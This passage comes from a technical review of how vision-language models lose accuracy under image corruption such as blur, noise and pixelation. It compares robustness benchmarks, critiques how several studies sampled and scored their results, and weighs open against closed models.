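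#### The language model

The language model is a less likely cause of the family gaps. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 both build on Qwen3 language models, yet InternVL3.5 lost more accuracy at both sizes. In older tests by Ishmam and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, which use the same vision encoder with language models of different sizes, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points, so the larger language model did not reduce the loss. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because the developers also trained the models on different data or for different lengths of time. A better test would pair several language models with one frozen encoder.

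#### Handling of resolution

Gemma 3 uses a fixed 256 tokens per image, while Qwen3-VL uses more for larger images, which might explain why Gemma 3 lost more accuracy under pixelation and noise. But InternVL3.5 can also use many tokens, and its losses look similar to Gemma 3's. Shrinking images to Gemma 3's input size should also have reduced the effect of noise, but many MMBench images are probably smaller than that, so the software would enlarge them and keep the noise.

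Saxena and colleagues varied image resolution but not how each model processes the image, so their results can't isolate the effect of that processing. Since Qwen3-VL accepts images of almost any size, a tester could limit it to 256 tokens per image and see whether its accuracy losses under noise and pixelation rise to Gemma's level.

#### Quantisation and very small models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a phone or a cheap graphics card. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether it makes models more sensitive to blur. He compared Qwen2.5-VL 7B, quantised to 4 bits, with SmolVLM2, a model of 500 million parameters at 16 bits, on 100 pictures that both had handled correctly. He then added two more versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same pictures:

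| Model | Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Blurred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |

Erol concludes that quantisation adds three points of blur sensitivity and that the larger Qwen model is more robust than the smaller one, but calls both effects only directional because the sample is small.

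The quantisation result looks like a product of how Erol chose the pictures. He kept only pictures that the 4-bit version of the 7B model answered correctly when clean, so it scored 100% on the clean pictures and the 16-bit version scored lower. Both versions got 97% of the blurred pictures right, so on this evidence quantisation made no difference to accuracy on blurred images.

The test was also easy. The blur had a nominal width of 2 pixels, but the program applied it on a 5 × 5 pixel grid, which cut off its edges and reduced the effective width to about 1.3 pixels. For captions, Erol counted an answer as correct if it shared one word of at least three letters with the reference, so a model could miss most of a blurred scene and still pass. SmolVLM2's three-point loss is therefore weak evidence that tiny models handle corruption as well as larger ones. On clean VQAv2 questions, SmolVLM2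 scored 47.8%, against 55.6% for the quantised Qwen.

The vision encoder has the strongest support of the six candidates because changing it altered both the size and the pattern of the accuracy losses. How developers train the encoder, including whether they use noisy or badly resized pictures, may matter as much as its design.

### Why the suites rank models differently

Three developers have models in both VLM-RobustBench and Bench-C, although two of them are represented by different generations. The VLM-RobustBench figures are averages over each family on MMBench:

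| Developer's models | Drop, VLM-RobustBench | Drop, Bench-C | Corrupted accuracy, VLM-RobustBench | Corrupted accuracy, Bench-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Qwen3-VL; Qwen2.5-VL) | 2.0 points | 11.5 points | 87.7% | 55.2% |
| Molmo (Molmo2; Molmo) | 2.3 points | 7.2 points | 86.2% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.8 points | 6.1 points | 82.5% | 36.7% |

The two suites rank the three model families in opposite orders by accuracy drop but in the same order by accuracy on corrupted images, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. On Bench-C, Gemma 3, like Falcon2, had fewer correct answers to lose than Qwen2.5-VL.

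Gemma 3 again scores below Qwen2.5-VL on R-Bench, which also measures accuracy on corrupted images. But the InternVL models score higher than Qwen on R-Bench, whereas Qwen3-VL scores higher than InternVL3.5 on VLM-RobustBench. The InternVL models at the top of the R-Bench list have 78 and 241 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 32 billion, so the two comparisons don't match models of similar size.

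MMCBench and B-AVIBench disagree for similar reasons. InstructBLIP came second of 38 models on MMCBench's caption matching but tied for seventh of 14 on B-AVIBench for the share of its clean score it kept. The models in both rankings date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them, so the rankings are of little use for choosing a model now.

### Open and closed models

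Evidence that open models are less robust than closed ones is mixed after accounting for accuracy on clean inputs. In Liu and colleagues' medical test, commercial and general open models lost almost the same number of accuracy points, although the commercial models were about seven points more accurate on clean scans.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about three quarters of their accuracy on Garg and colleagues' faulty photographs of household products, while the open models Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B kept 51% and 42%. Clean accuracy explains little of that gap, because both open models identified more than 85% of the products in good photographs. But the open models were older than the closed ones, so newer training recipes could explain the gap just as well as better data or more computing power.

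In the conference version of VLM-RobustBench, which includes GPT-5.4-mini, Saxena and colleagues report that models in every family, including very large ones, are weak to mild spatial distortions. The abstract gives no separate figures for GPT-5.4-mini.

*BRUCE* puts Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash beside open models, but its summary score is a poor basis for comparing the two groups. Rehman and Shafique, who built the benchmark, call the score the Robustness Corruption Index. It is the average of four terms:

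$$\mathrm{RCI} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(D_{\text{acc}} + D_{\text{cal}} + D_{\text{ent}} + D_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

RCI has four terms, and a higher RCI means a less robust model. The first term, $D_{\text{acc}}$, is one minus accuracy retained. The second is the change in calibration error, and the third is the fall in how evenly the model spreads its answers over the options. The fourth is a weighted sum over types of failure, such as misreading text or misjudging a shape.

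For models that give no confidence scores, including many closed ones, Rehman and Shafique leave out the calibration term and average the other three. This can penalise or favour a model, although they argue that it does neither. For example, if a hypothetical model has a calibration term of 0.05 and values of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.30 for the other terms, its RCI is 0.14 with the calibration term and 0.17 without it. The model therefore looks less robust if its developer withholds its confidence scores.

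The failure term has another problem. As printed, it uses the probability of each type of failure given that the model has failed. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the term depends on which kinds of mistake a model makes and not on how often it makes them. Comparing $D_{\text{acc}}$ alone would be safer. Rehman and Shafique tried several other weightings and found that the scores stayed closely correlated (about 0.95 to 0.99), but that check doesn't address either problem.

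*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside open models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. It blurred selected elements of scientific figures and used GPT-4o to grade the responses. GPT-5.2's quality score fell from 91.6 to 88.9 when a reader could infer the blurred element from the rest of the figure, and to 81.7 when a reader could not. The leading models lost roughly 8 to 10 points in the second case. Corrupting the whole image mixes the two cases, which is one reason a single drop in score can't show whether a closed model sees better or only guesses better.

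No paired corruption results seem to exist yet for the flagship models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since mid-2026. Saxena and colleagues plan to release their test code. Running all 135 conditions on a closed model would take about 117,000 requests for their MMBench sample alone. Running only the clean condition, the condition without images and the ten most harmful settings would take about 10,000.
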